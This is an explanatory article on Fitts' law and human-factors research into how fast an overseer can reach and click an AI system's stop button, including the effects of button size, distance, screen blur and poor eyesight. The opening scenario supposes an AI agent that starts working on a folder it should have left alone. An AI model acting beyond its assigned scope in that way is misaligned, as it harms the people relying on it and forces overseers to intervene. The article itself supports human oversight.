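# How fast a person can press an AI system's stop control: Fitts' law, blurred vision and operator condition

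## What decides how quickly a person can press a stop control?

An override control is any button, key, switch or command that a person uses to halt an automated system or take over from it. Examples include the red, mushroom-shaped emergency stop on a factory machine and the on-screen stop button used by someone supervising an AI system. The protection such a control gives depends partly on how soon a person can press it after something goes wrong. Part of that time is spent moving the hand or cursor to the button, and psychologists have had a workable formula for this part since the 1950s. The formula, called Fitts' law, gives an average movement time based on the control's distance and size. Fitts (1954) reported the experiments behind it in *The Information Capacity of the Human Motor System*.

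### From the fault to the halt

Suppose an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps without asking for approval at each one, is clearing out a company's file store. An overseer watches a log of its actions scroll down the screen, with a stop button in a corner of the window. When the agent starts on a folder it should have left alone, the overseer has to notice the odd line in the log (detection), judge that it is a real fault and worth a halt (decision), and move the cursor to the button and click (movement). Even after the click, the system needs some time to stop. A software agent may already have sent a command that runs to its end, and a robot arm has to brake.

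Detection and decision together make up the reaction time, which runs from the start of the fault to the start of the hand's movement. Movement time, MT for short, runs from there to the press. So:

total stopping time = reaction time + movement time + the time the system takes to halt

Adding the times for each stage is only right if the stages do not affect one another. It would be wrong if, for instance, a small button also made people slower to start moving. Fitts and Peterson (1964), in *Information Capacity of Discrete Motor Responses*, tested this with six young men. Each held a metal stylus on a starting plate, watched two lamps and, when one lit up, struck the target on that side as fast as he could. They timed the reaction, until the stylus left the plate, separately from the movement to the target. The targets were 3, 6 or 12 inches away and between an eighth of an inch and an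 inch wide. Each one-unit increase in the difficulty of hitting the target added 74 milliseconds to the movement but only 5.4 to the reaction. The size and position of a button therefore have little practical effect on reaction time.

The reactions in that experiment took a little under 0.3 seconds, about as long as many of the movements. The men knew that a lamp would light exactly two seconds after a warning signal, and what to do when it did. Their reaction time does not apply to the overseer with the log, who has no warning signal and must first work out whether there is anything to react to.

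The same experiments also suggest that stop buttons are harder to press quickly and accurately because they are rarely needed. In one variation, one target of each pair came up 92 percent of the time. The men took 326 milliseconds to start toward the rare target and 268 to start toward the usual one, and they missed the rare target on 22 percent of attempts, against 8 percent for the usual one. Part of that gap arose because the rare target was on the side of the weaker hand. But when both targets were equally likely, the men took 293 milliseconds to start toward the target on that side and 279 to start toward the other, and missed them on 10 and 8 percent of attempts, so most of the gap was due to rarity.

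### Two plates and a stylus

Fitts' law came from a simpler task. Fitts had sixteen right-handed college men tap two metal plates in turn with a stylus for fifteen seconds at a time. He tested all sixteen combinations of four plate widths (2, 1, ½ and ¼ inch) and four distances between the plates' centres (2, 4, 8 and 16 inches). Strips on either side of each plate registered overshoots and undershoots. Fitts told the men to put accuracy ahead of speed, and with a light, pencil-sized stylus they missed only 1.2 percent of the time.

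The men tapped more slowly when the plates were narrower or farther apart. A tap took 180 milliseconds with the widest plates at the shortest distance and 731 with the narrowest at the longest. When distance and width increased in proportion, taps took about the same time. In four of the arrangements, the plates were exactly eight times as far apart as they were wide: 2 inches apart and ¼ inch wide, 4 and ½, 8 and 1, and 16 and 2. The average taps took 392, 372, 357 and 388 milliseconds, respectively.

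Muscle power mattered little. When the men changed from a one-ounce stylus to a one-pound stylus, they slowed by no more than 12 percent in any arrangement. They used the heavy stylus on the second day, so practice may have hidden some of the slowing. In two further tasks, other volunteers moved washers from pin to pin or small pins from hole to hole. Their times were slower but followed the same pattern. Fitts concluded that speed is limited by how precisely the nervous system can control a movement, and he looked for a way to measure that.

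### The formula

He found it in communication engineering. Claude Shannon had shown in the 1940s how much information a noisy line can carry: at most its bandwidth times log2((P + N)/N) bits per second, where P is the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely possibilities.) A person who tries to repeat the same movement never quite does, and the endpoints scatter. Fitts treated the length of the movement as the signal and the scatter as the noise. A narrow target tolerates little scatter, so a hit demands more information. He named the minimum amount the index of difficulty, ID:

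ID = log2(2A/W)

with A for the distance and W for the width of the target. One can read the index as a number of halvings. Start with a range twice as long as the movement, cut it in half again and again, and count the cuts until the piece is as narrow as the target. For plates 16 inches apart and a quarter of an inch wide, 32 inches shrink to a quarter of an inch after seven cuts, so the difficulty is 7 bits. The men made that movement in 0.731 seconds, a rate of 9.6 bits per second. Most of the other arrangements came out close to 10 or 11, and the best rates in the three tasks lay between about 10 and 12. If the rate is roughly constant, the time must grow in step with the index.

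Researchers who study computer interfaces mostly write the law in a slightly different form, which MacKenzie (1992), in *Movement Time Prediction in Human-Computer Interfaces*, recommended:

MT = a + b log2(A/W + 1)

- MT is the average movement time, here in milliseconds.
- A is the distance from the starting point to the centre of the target.
- W is the width of the target along the line of movement. It needs the same unit as A, and since only the ratio of the two counts, inches and pixels do equally well.
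- The logarithm, log2(A/W + 1), is the index of difficulty in bits.
- b is the slope, the extra time that each further bit costs.
- a is the intercept, the time that remains when the difficulty is zero. A fixed part of the task, such as the click of the mouse button, can end up in it.

The "+ 1" brings the formula closer to Shannon's theorem and fits the measurements slightly better. It also prevents the index from going negative. In one experiment that MacKenzie cites, people pointed at a string of text 6 centimetres long from 2 centimetres away. An older version of the index gave that movement a negative difficulty, but with the "+ 1" it comes to 0.42 bits. For distant targets the new index is about one bit lower than the 1954 one, so difficulties quoted in bits in two papers may not be directly comparable.

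Most on-screen buttons are rectangles, so the width used in Fitts' law must be defined carefully. MacKenzie tested several definitions with a mouse and found two that work well: the width along the cursor's line of approach, and the smaller of the button's width and height. Under either definition, a button 78 pixels wide and 18 pixels tall is an 18-pixel target when the cursor approaches from straight below.

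### Why the law holds

The comparison with a noisy line gives roughly the right curve but doesn't explain what the hand does. Fitts and Peterson noted that the comparison is inexact, because Shannon's ratio is between powers and theirs is between lengths. *A Cybernetic Understanding of Fitts' Law* argues that the comparison merely assumes some rate of information in the nerves, and that the law is easier to understand as a loop in which a person moves, sees where the cursor is, and corrects.

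In 1963, Crossman and Goodeve proposed a theory that derives Fitts' law by treating a movement as a series of submovements. *Optimality in Human Motor Performance* (Meyer, Abrams and colleagues, 1988) describes the theory before criticising it. In the theory, each submovement takes the same time and covers the same share, p, of the remaining distance. If A is the initial distance to the target and W is the target's width, the distance left after n submovements is A(1 − p)ⁿ, and the series ends once this is less than W/2. The number of submovements and the total time therefore both grow with the logarithm of 2A/W, as Fitts' law states.

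A later estimate was that each submovement covers 93 percent of the remaining distance and takes about 200 milliseconds. If the centre of a button is 300 pixels away, the first submovement leaves the cursor 21 pixels from it and the second leaves it 1.5 pixels away. One submovement is therefore enough to reach a button 78 pixels wide, which extends 39 pixels either side of its centre, but a button 18 pixels wide requires a second.

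This theory is too simple to fit the evidence. If it were right, a given target would need a correction either every time or never, but in experiments corrections become gradually more common as targets get harder. People would also never miss, because they would keep correcting until they reached the target. The first submovement would take the same time for every target, which it usually does not. And because each submovement covers more than 90 percent of the remaining distance, two would be enough for nearly every target researchers have used, which is too few steps to produce a smooth logarithmic curve.

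Meyer and colleagues kept the submovements and added noise. In their model, a person aims a fast first movement at the centre of the target. Muscle force varies at random, and faster movements scatter more widely, with the standard deviation of the endpoints proportional to distance divided by duration. If the first movement misses, a second, smaller one corrects the error, and that one can miss too. Moving faster shortens the first movement but makes a correction more likely, so people choose the speed that minimizes the average total time. This minimum time is longer for far or narrow targets.

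The model also predicts how often people should need the correction. They should need it in 64 percent of attempts when the target is four times as far away as it is wide, which is about the ratio for the 78-pixel button, and in 82 percent at sixteen times, which is close to the ratio for the 18-pixel button. The model leads to a square root of A/W where Fitts' law has a logarithm. The two curves are close over the usual range, and the square root fits the 1954 tapping data slightly better (it explains 97.4 percent of the variation in the light-stylus times, against 96.6 percent for the logarithm). The difference is too small to matter for the layout of a control panel, but the logarithm is probably a convenient approximation to another function.

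A simulation by Fischer, Bachinski and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity*, produced Fitts' law from few assumptions. They gave a learning algorithm control of a virtual arm with seven joint movements and noisy muscles, and rewarded it only for reaching targets quickly. Nobody programmed Fitts' law into it. The trained arm made 6,500 test movements, all successful, and its median movement times increased almost perfectly linearly with the index of difficulty. For targets of 4 bits it made a rapid first movement and then a long run of small corrections; for targets of 2 bits the corrections were generally shorter. The algorithm always had the arm's exact position, which no human operator has, so the simulation supports the part of the theory about noise and haste but provides little evidence about sight.

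Mouse movements have the same structure. *Short-time, Wavelet-inspired Mouse Submovement Detection* (2026) describes them as large, fast submovements followed by smaller, slower ones that overlap in time. It reports that in first-person targeting games, extra submovements lengthen a task more than proportionally. Balakrishnan (2004), in *"Beating" Fitts' law*, concludes from the theory by Meyer and colleagues that distance mainly affects the first fast movement, while width mainly affects the visual corrections at the end, when the person has to see whether the cursor is on the target. Anything that makes the button harder to see should therefore slow the person most when the button is small, and formulas for blurred vision add a term for this effect.

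Sight is only part of what determines speed, though. When Meyer and colleagues had people turn a handle toward a target without seeing their progress, the durations followed the same pattern. Earlier experiments without sight also found times in line with Fitts' law, but people missed clearly more often.

### Very easy movements

If a target is close and large enough, a person can hit it with a ballistic movement, one too short or too fast to correct by sight along the way. The usual limit is about 200 milliseconds, because the eye needs time to see an error and the muscles need time to respond. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), drawing on Gan and Hoffmann (1988), puts ballistic movements below an index of difficulty of about 3 bits and visually controlled ones above 3 to 4 bits.

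Precision does not limit the speed of ballistic movements, so their times no longer follow the line. In the 1954 data for the 2-inch plates, going from 1 to 2 bits added 23 milliseconds, going from 2 to 3 added 76, and going from 3 to 4 added 109. People evidently cannot tap much faster than five or six times a second, however large the target. A straight line drawn through the harder tasks and extended to easier ones will therefore predict times that are too short, and MacKenzie reports that early researchers found this below 3 bits.

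There is no sharp boundary between targets that people hit in one movement and targets that need a correction. In the theory by Meyer and colleagues, a single movement with no correction is quickest only when the distance to the target is less than about 0.8 times its width, for somebody who wants to hit it 95 percent of the time. Three bits corresponds to a distance of 4 times the width on the original index and 7 times on the newer one. People can often hit such a target in one movement, but they would take less time on average if they moved faster and accepted an occasional correction. Which they do under pressure may well vary from person to person.

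### Whose constants, and how many misses

Fitts' law has no universal values for a and b. Researchers estimate them by timing a particular group of people using a particular device over a range of distances and widths, then fitting a straight line to the average times. MacKenzie collected six published equations for the mouse alone, with slopes from 83 to 430 milliseconds per bit and intercepts from −107 to 1,320 milliseconds. For a 4-bit target, they give times from about 0.8 to 3.0 seconds. The studies differed in the task and in how they defined the index of difficulty, so this range doesn't measure how much people differ, but it is a good reason to check where constants came from before using them. MacKenzie distrusts any intercept above a few hundred milliseconds because it suggests that the measurement included something besides aimed movement.

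The intercept and slope can also change independently. Between the practice session and a later experiment, the intercept for the men whom Fitts and Peterson timed fell by 28 milliseconds, while the slope stayed at 74 milliseconds per bit. Practice had made easy and hard movements faster by the same small amount. *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) describes a simulated mouse user with the same slope as a real one but a smaller intercept. Drilling operators on a stop button may thus save a few hundredths of a second in movement time, but it will not reduce the extra time needed to hit a small button instead of a large one.

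The formula gives an average time, and some presses take longer. People can press faster if they accept more misses, so a time means little without the error rate, which is the share of attempts in which the first press misses the control. The formula conventionally assumes a rate of about 4 percent. When volunteers miss more or less often than that, MacKenzie recommends that researchers adjust the target width before fitting the line. For example, volunteers who miss a 5-centimetre target only 2 percent of the time are in effect aiming at one about 4.45 centimetres wide. Published studies have had error rates from 0 to 25 percent, and few made the adjustment. An operator facing a deadline may well hurry enough to miss more than 4 percent of the time, and the formula then gives the time for a more careful press than the operator makes.

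### A stop button 300 pixels away

*Blur Effects on User Performance in Target-Pointing Tasks* (Tomihari, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2026) provides suitable constants for an on-screen stop button. Twelve students aged 20 to 26 used an ordinary mouse to click circles on a large monitor under six levels of blur. The fitted formula has extra terms for blur, which are zero when the picture is sharp, leaving Fitts' law with a = 56.8 milliseconds and b = 200 milliseconds per bit. On a sharp screen, the students missed 4.4 percent of the time, close to the conventional 4 percent.

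Suppose the cursor rests 300 pixels from the centre of the stop button, about 8 centimetres on that monitor. For a small button, 18 pixels or 5 millimetres across, A/W + 1 = 300/18 + 1 = 17.67. The base-2 logarithm is 4.14 bits, so the movement time is 56.8 + 200 × 4.14, or about 885 milliseconds. For a large button, 78 pixels or 2 centimetres across, the same calculation gives 2.28 bits and about 512 milliseconds. The small button takes 373 milliseconds longer to reach, which is more than the reaction time of the men who were waiting for a lamp.

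| Distance (pixels) | Width (pixels) | Index of difficulty (bits) | Movement time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 18 | 4.14 | 885 |
| 150 | 18 | 3.22 | 701 |
| 300 | 36 | 3.22 | 701 |
| 300 | 78 | 2.28 | 512 |
| 150 | 78 | 1.55 | 366 |
| 300 | 156 | 1.55 | 366 |

Halving the distance and doubling the width have the same effect, because both halve the ratio A/W. Either change saves 184 milliseconds for the small button and 146 for the large one. No single halving or doubling can save more than b, here 200 milliseconds. As a button is enlarged, the savings shrink while it takes up more and more of the screen, so the first enlargement of a tiny button saves the most time for the space it uses.

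Averaged over all eight combinations of distance and width in the experiment, the formula gives 842 milliseconds for a sharp screen, close to the 838 the students took. However, the students' easiest target was the large button at 300 pixels, so the two rows at 366 milliseconds fall outside what Tomihari and colleagues measured. They also fall well within the range where real times tend to exceed the formula's prediction, so I expect a real operator to need somewhat longer than 366 milliseconds.

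The students' times run from one click to the next, with the next circle already marked in red, so they include the brief moment before the cursor starts moving. Their hands were already on the mouse in every trial, but an overseer whose hands are on the keyboard or holding a cup has to reach for the mouse first. MacKenzie lists that reach among the times that one must know separately before applying the law. The mouse constants don't apply to a hand striking a physical emergency stop, so a and b must be measured on that movement.

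## How much time does blurred vision add?

The times of 885 milliseconds for the small stop button and 512 for the large one apply to a sharp screen. Tomihari and colleagues also ran their clicking task with a blurred picture, and the strongest blur made the students about a third slower. They then looked for a formula that predicts the delay from the button's size and distance, and calculated how much larger a button must be to offset the delay.

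### A ring of blurred circles

Each student clicked around a ring of 21 circles, crossing to the far side every time. The circles were 12, 18, 36 or 78 pixels wide, and the cursor had to travel 300 or 500 pixels from one to the next. With six levels of blur, that came to 1,008 selections per student and 12,096 in all. The software blurred the whole screen, including the cursor. Hits and misses made different sounds, and a student who missed had to keep trying for the same circle.

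The software used Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, giving the nearest ones the most weight. The blur level, B, is the width in pixels of the square being averaged, so B = 1 leaves the picture unchanged. B overstates how far the blur spreads, because pixels near the edge of the square have almost no weight. At B = 101, the strongest level, the weights have a standard deviation of 15.5 pixels. This is still severe for a small target, since an 18-pixel circle keeps only about 16 percent of its contrast with the background at its centre. A 78-pixel circle keeps about 96 percent.

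Average movement time rose 34 percent, from 838 milliseconds on the sharp screen to 1,125 at the strongest blur. The strongest blur added 206 milliseconds for the widest circles (from 586 to 792) and 408 for the narrowest, 12-pixel circles (from 1,113 to 1,521). The 408 figure is uncertain because Tomihari and colleagues kept every trial in the analysis, however slow, and times for the 12-pixel circles varied so much that no two blur levels differed significantly. Distance had no detectable effect on how much time blur added.

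Blur also made the students miss more often. Their error rate was 4.4 percent on the sharp screen and 19.7 percent over the whole experiment. For the widest circles, it was at most 6 percent at every blur level.

The movement times cover only the 9,713 selections in which the first click hit the target. If a student missed a blurred circle and needed another half second to hit it, the average excludes both the first attempt and the extra half second. An operator who misses a stop button has to click again, so blur must add more to the average delay before the system receives the command than it adds to these movement times.

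### Putting blur into the formula

Fitts' law has no term for blur, so it predicts the same time for a given button however badly the operator sees it. Tomihari and colleagues fitted the law to their 48 averages, one for each combination of distance, width and blur level, as a baseline for three kinds of correction.

The simplest correction is a fixed delay that depends on the blur alone:

MT = a + b log2(A/W + 1) + c(B − 1)

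The extra term uses B − 1 instead of B so that it is zero when the picture is sharp. The fitted value of c is 2.52 milliseconds, so in this equation the strongest blur adds 252 milliseconds to every movement, whatever the button's size. The students' times contradict this, since blur added about twice as much time on the narrowest circles as on the widest.

A shrunken width gets closer to what the students described. They said that under strong blur they could not tell whether the cursor had entered the circle. A person in that position may steer for the middle to be safe and so give up the outer part of the target. If the lost strip grows in proportion to the blur, the formula becomes:

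MT = a + b log2[A/(W − c(B − 1)) + 1]

Here c is 0.0946, which subtracts 9.5 pixels from every target at the strongest blur. This reduces a 12-pixel circle to 2.5 pixels, but a 78-pixel circle only to 68.5.

Chapuis and Dragicevic (2008), in *Small Targets*, trace the idea of subtracting something from the target's width to Welford, whose 1969 formula subtracted a constant for hand tremor. In their experiment, with sharp targets as small as one pixel, they magnified the picture and the hand movement separately. They concluded that a tiny target's size on the screen matters as much as how precisely the hand must move.

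A shrunken width alone can't explain why blur slows people on large targets. Taking 9.5 pixels off a 78-pixel circle should cost about 29 milliseconds, and the students lost 206. Tomihari and colleagues therefore let blur lengthen the distance as well:

MT = a + b log2[(A + d(B − 1))/(W − c(B − 1)) + 1]

With c = 0.0738 and d = 1.88, the strongest blur subtracts 7.4 pixels from the target width and adds 188 pixels to the distance. The added distance represents a slower approach by a person who sees the moving cursor less well, not a longer cursor path.

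The table compares the formulas with the students' times. The added times are for the strongest blur, averaged over the two distances.

| Formula | Added time, 78-pixel circle (ms) | Added time, 12-pixel circle (ms) | Adjusted R² | AIC | Average error on an unseen condition (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitts' law without blur | 0 | 0 | 0.8342 | 586.5 | 84 |
| Fixed delay | 252 | 252 | 0.9455 | 534.0 | 49 |
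| Shrunken width | 29 | 412 | 0.9444 | 535.0 | 49 |
| Shrunken width and lengthened distance | 124 | 385 | 0.9567 | 523.9 | 45 |
| *Students' times* | *206* | *408* | | | |

Adjusted R² is the share of the variation that a formula explains, with a deduction for each constant it uses. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) also weighs fit against the number of constants, and lower is better. By a common rule of thumb, a formula more than 10 points behind the best has no real support. The fixed-delay formula is 10.1 points behind the one that changes both width and distance. That is barely over the threshold, and AIC is calculated here as if the 48 averages were independent, although they all come from the same twelve people.

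For the last column, Tomihari and colleagues left out one of the 48 conditions at a time, fitted each formula to the other 47 and predicted the time for the one left out. This is a fair test of whether a formula extends to a new button size or blur level within the range they studied. It gives little evidence about new people, because the same students supplied both the fitted and the predicted times.

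They also tried all three corrections in a version of the law that gives distance and width separate slopes. The extra constant did not improve the score, which was 527.4 for the best of these formulas.

The winning formula predicts well for small targets but gives only about 60 percent of the measured delay for large ones. Averaged over all four widths, it predicts 1,076 milliseconds at the strongest blur, while the students took 1,125. Blur slowed the students by almost the same proportion on the widest circles (35 percent) and the narrowest (37 percent). Tomihari and colleagues did not try a formula that multiplies the sharp-screen time by a factor for blur, which would reproduce that pattern with one fewer constant.

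A delay that ignores the target's size may be enough to model the vergence-accommodation conflict, in which a virtual-reality headset makes the eyes turn toward an object at one distance while focusing at another. In *The Effect of Visual Depth on the Vergence-Accommodation Conflict on 3D Selection*, Bashar, Barrera Machuca and colleagues had eighteen people point at spheres at six apparent depths, from 67 centimetres to 4 metres. Their best formula keeps the distance and width terms unchanged and adds a delay that depends only on depth, which improves the AIC from −136 to −272. But all their spheres were fairly large, about the size of a 55- to 135-pixel circle on the students' monitor seen from 60 centimetres, so the experiment could easily have missed an extra delay for small targets.

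### The stop button on a blurred screen

At B = 101, the small stop button, 18 pixels wide and 300 pixels from the cursor, has an effective distance of 300 + 188 = 488 pixels and an effective width of 18 − 7.38 = 10.62 pixels. Dividing the distance by the width and adding 1 gives 46.95, whose base-2 logarithm is 5.55 bits. The movement time is 56.8 + 200 × 5.55, or about 1,167 milliseconds, which is 282 milliseconds more than on a sharp screen. For the 78-pixel button, the same steps give 654 milliseconds, an increase of 141.

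| Blur level (B) | 18-pixel button (ms) | Added by blur (ms) | 78-pixel button (ms) | Added by blur (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 885 | 0 | 512 | 0 |
| 21 | 941 | 56 | 544 | 32 |
| 41 | 996 | 111 | 574 | 62 |
| 61 | 1,051 | 166 | 602 | 90 |
| 81 | 1,108 | 223 | 628 | 116 |
| 101 | 1,167 | 282 | 654 | 141 |

The figures for the small button are more trustworthy than those for the large one. In a second experiment, Tomihari and colleagues fitted the same formula to six new people, and those constants give almost the same increase for the small button at the strongest blur, 275 milliseconds. For the large button, they give only 85 milliseconds. Blur slowed the twelve students by 206 milliseconds on circles of that size, so a designer would do better to allow about 200 milliseconds for the large button than to rely on either calculation.

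Even with that allowance, the large button on the blurriest screen takes about 710 milliseconds, less than the small button on a perfectly sharp screen. An organisation that can't control how well its overseers see the screen can therefore still save more time by using a large button than it would by bringing a small one into perfect focus.

The formula fails for very small targets. At B = 101 it subtracts 7.4 pixels from the target's width, so a target narrower than that has no width left and the logarithm is undefined. People would still sometimes hit such a target, by luck or after several tries. The smallest circle in the experiments was 12 pixels wide, so they did not test the formula below that size.

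### How much larger must the button be?

If blur acts like a smaller and more distant button, a larger button should cancel it. Call the necessary extra width ΔW. The blurred, enlarged button takes as long as the original on a sharp screen when the two ratios inside the logarithm are equal:

(A + d(B − 1))/(W − c(B − 1) + ΔW) = A/W

Multiplying both sides by the two denominators gives WA + Wd(B − 1) = AW − Ac(B − 1) + AΔW. The term AW appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves:

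ΔW = (B − 1)(cA + dW)/A

The intercept and slope no longer appear, so the result depends on how strongly blur affects a person but not on that person's general speed with the mouse. The result is the sum of c(B − 1), which restores the strip that blur took off the target, and d(B − 1)W/A, which widens the target in proportion to the added distance.

For the small button at the strongest blur, the two parts are 7.4 and 11.3 pixels. The button must grow from 18 pixels to about 37, or from 5 millimetres to 1 centimetre on the students' monitor. The 78-pixel button must grow by 56 pixels to 134, or nearly 4 centimetres. It loses less time than the small button but needs more extra pixels, because each pixel added to a large target saves so little time.

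Tomihari and colleagues give a matching formula for moving the button closer instead, in which the distance must shrink by (B − 1)(d + cA/W). The small button would have to move 311 pixels closer, but it is only 300 pixels away, so no position could make up for the blur. The large button would have to sit about 84 pixels from the cursor, much nearer than any target in the experiments. They did not test moving the button closer to make up for blur.

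### Six people with enlarged targets

Tomihari and colleagues tested enlargement on the six people from the second experiment, who were 20 to 23 years old. The participants first clicked blurred circles of the usual four widths at distances of 300 and 1,100 pixels. The researchers then fitted the formula to each person separately, calculated ΔW for every condition, and had the same people repeat the task with the enlarged circles.

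With circles of the original size, average movement time rose 20.6 percent, from 1,033 milliseconds on the sharp screen to 1,246 at the strongest blur. With enlarged circles, it rose 5.6 percent, from 993 to 1,049 milliseconds. The volunteers also found the blurred screens easier to use with the larger circles.

Practice may explain part of this improvement, because the enlarged circles always came in the second block. The volunteers were 40 milliseconds faster in that block even on the sharp screen, where the formula enlarges nothing. The two percentages account for a general speed-up, because each is measured against the sharp-screen time of its own block, but they do not account for people getting better at clicking on blurred circles in particular.

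One volunteer also accounts for much of the gain. The team had described the test earlier in a set of Japanese slides, *ポインティングにおける低視力者のためのターゲットサイズ補正*, by 富張 (Tomihari), 木下 and colleagues, which list the gap between each person's fastest and slowest blur levels.

| Volunteer | Gap without enlargement (ms) | Gap with enlargement (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 164 | 151 |
| 2 | 146 | 88 |
| 3 | 160 | 121 |
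| 4 | 695 | 66 |
| 5 | 267 | 71 |
| 6 | 195 | 158 |

The gap narrowed for all six volunteers. On average it fell by 60 percent, from 271 milliseconds to 109. Without volunteer 4, it fell by 37 percent, from 186 milliseconds to 118. According to the slides, enlargement did not fully cancel the effect of blur on misses. That is unsurprising, because Tomihari and colleagues chose the extra width to equalise times and had no comparable formula for errors.

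They then tested whether times on the enlarged, blurred circles were equivalent to times on the sharp screen. Unlike an ordinary significance test, which checks for a difference, an equivalence test has to show that any difference is too small to matter. They set the limit at one fifth of the standard deviation of the six people's differences, and none of the 40 comparisons showed equivalence.

With six people, none of the comparisons could have passed. The test requires the 90 percent confidence interval for the average difference to lie inside the limit. With a group this small, the interval extends 0.82 standard deviations to either side, four times the permitted amount, so even a measured difference of zero would fail. A single comparison would need at least about 70 people, and correcting for 40 comparisons would raise that number. The failed test is therefore not evidence against enlarging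 the buttons. The experiment as a whole supports the claim that larger buttons recover some of the time lost to blur, but it does not show whether they recover all of it.

According to the individual fits, at the strongest blur and with the cursor 300 pixels away, volunteer 6 would need an 18-pixel button enlarged to 23 pixels, while volunteer 4 would need it enlarged to 59. The group average of 37 would be larger than volunteer 6 needs and too small for volunteer 4. In *ポインティングにおける低視力者のためのターゲットサイズ補正*, the written report that accompanies the slides, 富張, 木下 and colleagues (2023) note that each user would first have to calibrate the tool with a round of clicking, and that careless clicking could spoil the result. A stop button shared by several people is simpler because it can be made large enough for the person whom blur slows most.

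### Clicking outside the laboratory

All eighteen people in the two experiments were young adults with normal or corrected vision, and all used a mouse. The constants do not apply to a touchscreen, where a finger hides the target, or to older operators, who may differ in eyesight and hand control. A computer simulated the blur, and the researchers did not match the blur levels to measured eyesight, so the results do not give a value of B for an operator who needs glasses but isn't wearing them.

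The ring of circles may have made strong blur look less harmful than it is. One volunteer reported that when the picture was very blurred, they guessed the next circle's position from the regular layout and clicked there. An overseer can do the same with a stop button that is always in the same corner, but not with one in a window that moves around the screen.

In another respect the task was harder than ordinary computer use, because many on-screen buttons change colour when the cursor reaches them and the circles did not. Fraser and Gutwin (2000) measured how much such a signal helps in *The Effects of Feedback on Targeting Performance in Visually Stressed Conditions*. They moved eighteen students back from a screen until they could no longer read the window's title bar, then had them click on circles 6 pixels wide. Each selection took 2.8 seconds without a signal, 2.6 when the circle lit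 up under the cursor and 2.4 when it made a sound. Misses per 32 circles fell from 10.6 to 4.1 with the highlight and to 3.0 with the sound. The saving would probably be smaller on a stop button of ordinary size, because these circles were only 2 millimetres wide, smaller than any in the blur experiments.

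## Does poor eyesight slow the hand as a blurred screen does?

The clicking experiments by Tomihari and colleagues degraded only the picture, not the participants' eyesight. Poor eyesight can mean a loss of sharpness, trouble seeing faint objects, or the loss of part of the visual field, and each affects a reach differently. Loss of sharpness probably has to be severe to slow the hand much. People who have lost their side vision, however, can need many seconds to move an ordinary cursor to a target.

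### What the eyes do during a reach

A person reaching for something looks at it early and keeps looking until the hand arrives. The target is therefore in the sharp centre of vision, while the hand or cursor moves through the edge of the visual field, where sight is coarse but good at detecting motion. In *Impact of simulated target blur on the preparation and execution of aiming*, Roberts, Maiden and Bennett describe how people use the two views. Before moving, a person uses the details of the target to plan how far and how hard to move. During the movement, they use the coarse view of the hand to correct its speed and direction. The hand enters central vision only near the end, when they can compare its position closely with the target's.

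Blur removes fine detail but leaves coarse motion visible, so it should interfere most before the hand moves and in the last centimetre or so of its travel, and least in between.

### Blurring the cursor and hiding it

Roberts and Bennett (2021), in *Online control of rapid target-directed aiming using blurred visual feedback*, compared the effects of blurring and hiding what people see as they aim. Ten people slid a stylus across a tablet with their hand hidden under a shelf, while a 1-centimetre square cursor on a screen showed the stylus's position. They aimed for a second square of the same size, 27 centimetres to the right. In some blocks of trials, the cursor, the target or both vanished as soon as the cursor left its starting position. In others, a translucent plastic sheet blurred them, slightly when it lay against the screen and severely when it stood 3 centimetres in front. Participants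 never learned how close they had come to the target, so they couldn't use one miss to correct the next attempt.

The table gives the average change from clear vision. Landing error is the distance from the target's centre at the end of the movement.

| Part of the display | Landing error, severe blur | Landing error, hidden | Reaction time, severe blur | Reaction time, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
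| Cursor | +15% | +449% | +3% | +12% |
| Target | +4% | +177% | +4% | +7% |
| Both | +36% | +518% | +1% | +19% |

With the cursor hidden but the target visible, the volunteers landed more than five times as far from the centre as usual. A blurred cursor was nearly as useful as a sharp one, and none of the changes under blur was statistically significant. Hiding the target mattered less than hiding the cursor. It did not significantly worsen accuracy, although the results varied widely, and blurring the target instead of hiding it made no significant difference. The volunteers had already seen the target and could steer the visible cursor to where they remembered it.

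The row for the cursor alone slightly understates the effect of blur, because the sheet ended 5 centimetres short of the target and the volunteers saw the cursor sharply for the last part of the movement. The row for both is a fairer comparison because the sheet covered everything.

Movement time barely changed in any condition for Roberts and Bennett's volunteers, but the strongest blur made the students in the clicking experiment a third slower. One reason may be that the students had to hit the circle, while the volunteers could stop wherever they thought the target was.

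The other likely reason is that the sheet blurred the screen much less. Through the farther sheet, the volunteers' eyesight fell to about 20/85, so they had to be 20 feet away to see what a person with standard sight sees from 85. That is worse than the thresholds for low vision or partial blindness that Roberts and Bennett quote. At 20/85 a person can just make out a gap of 4.3 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree). The weakest blur the students faced, B = 21, spreads each point with a standard deviation of about 5.5 minutes on their monitor, seen from 60 centimetres. If a gap must be roughly that wide to stay visible, the sheet's blur was slightly milder than B = 21.

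At that level, the blur formula adds 56 milliseconds for the 18-pixel stop button and 32 for the 78-pixel one. The average movement times under the farther sheet had a standard error of about 4 to 5 percent, or 40 to 50 milliseconds in a one-second movement. The ten people tested could easily have been slower by that much without it showing in the results, so the two sets of results are compatible.

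The same conversion puts the students' strongest blur at about 20/500. This figure is rough because a plastic sheet, a software filter and an unfocused eye all blur differently. Still, it suggests that the 34 percent slowdown applies to somebody who could hardly read the screen. An overseer whose eyesight is 20/85 without glasses would probably lose less than a tenth of a second moving to the stop button, and would have more trouble reading the log to decide whether to press it.

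### Blurred targets delay the start

In the later study, Roberts and colleagues kept the cursor sharp and blurred only the target. Fifteen people aimed at targets 16, 20 or 24 centimetres away. A target with faded edges looks smaller than a sharp one, and the smaller apparent size could itself slow people, so each volunteer first adjusted the targets until sharp and blurred ones looked the same size. At full contrast, a blurred target had to be almost 16 millimetres wide to match a sharp one 10 millimetres wide.

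Blur delayed the start of the movement. The volunteers took 501 milliseconds to start moving toward a sharp target that looked 10 millimetres wide, and 537 milliseconds for a blurred one that looked the same width. For the targets that looked smaller, the times were 470 and 528 milliseconds. Once the hand was moving, blur had no detectable effect on its speed or accuracy. Roberts and colleagues suggest that the volunteers needed longer to judge the position and size of a blurred target, and that this extra preparation may have reduced the need for corrections later.

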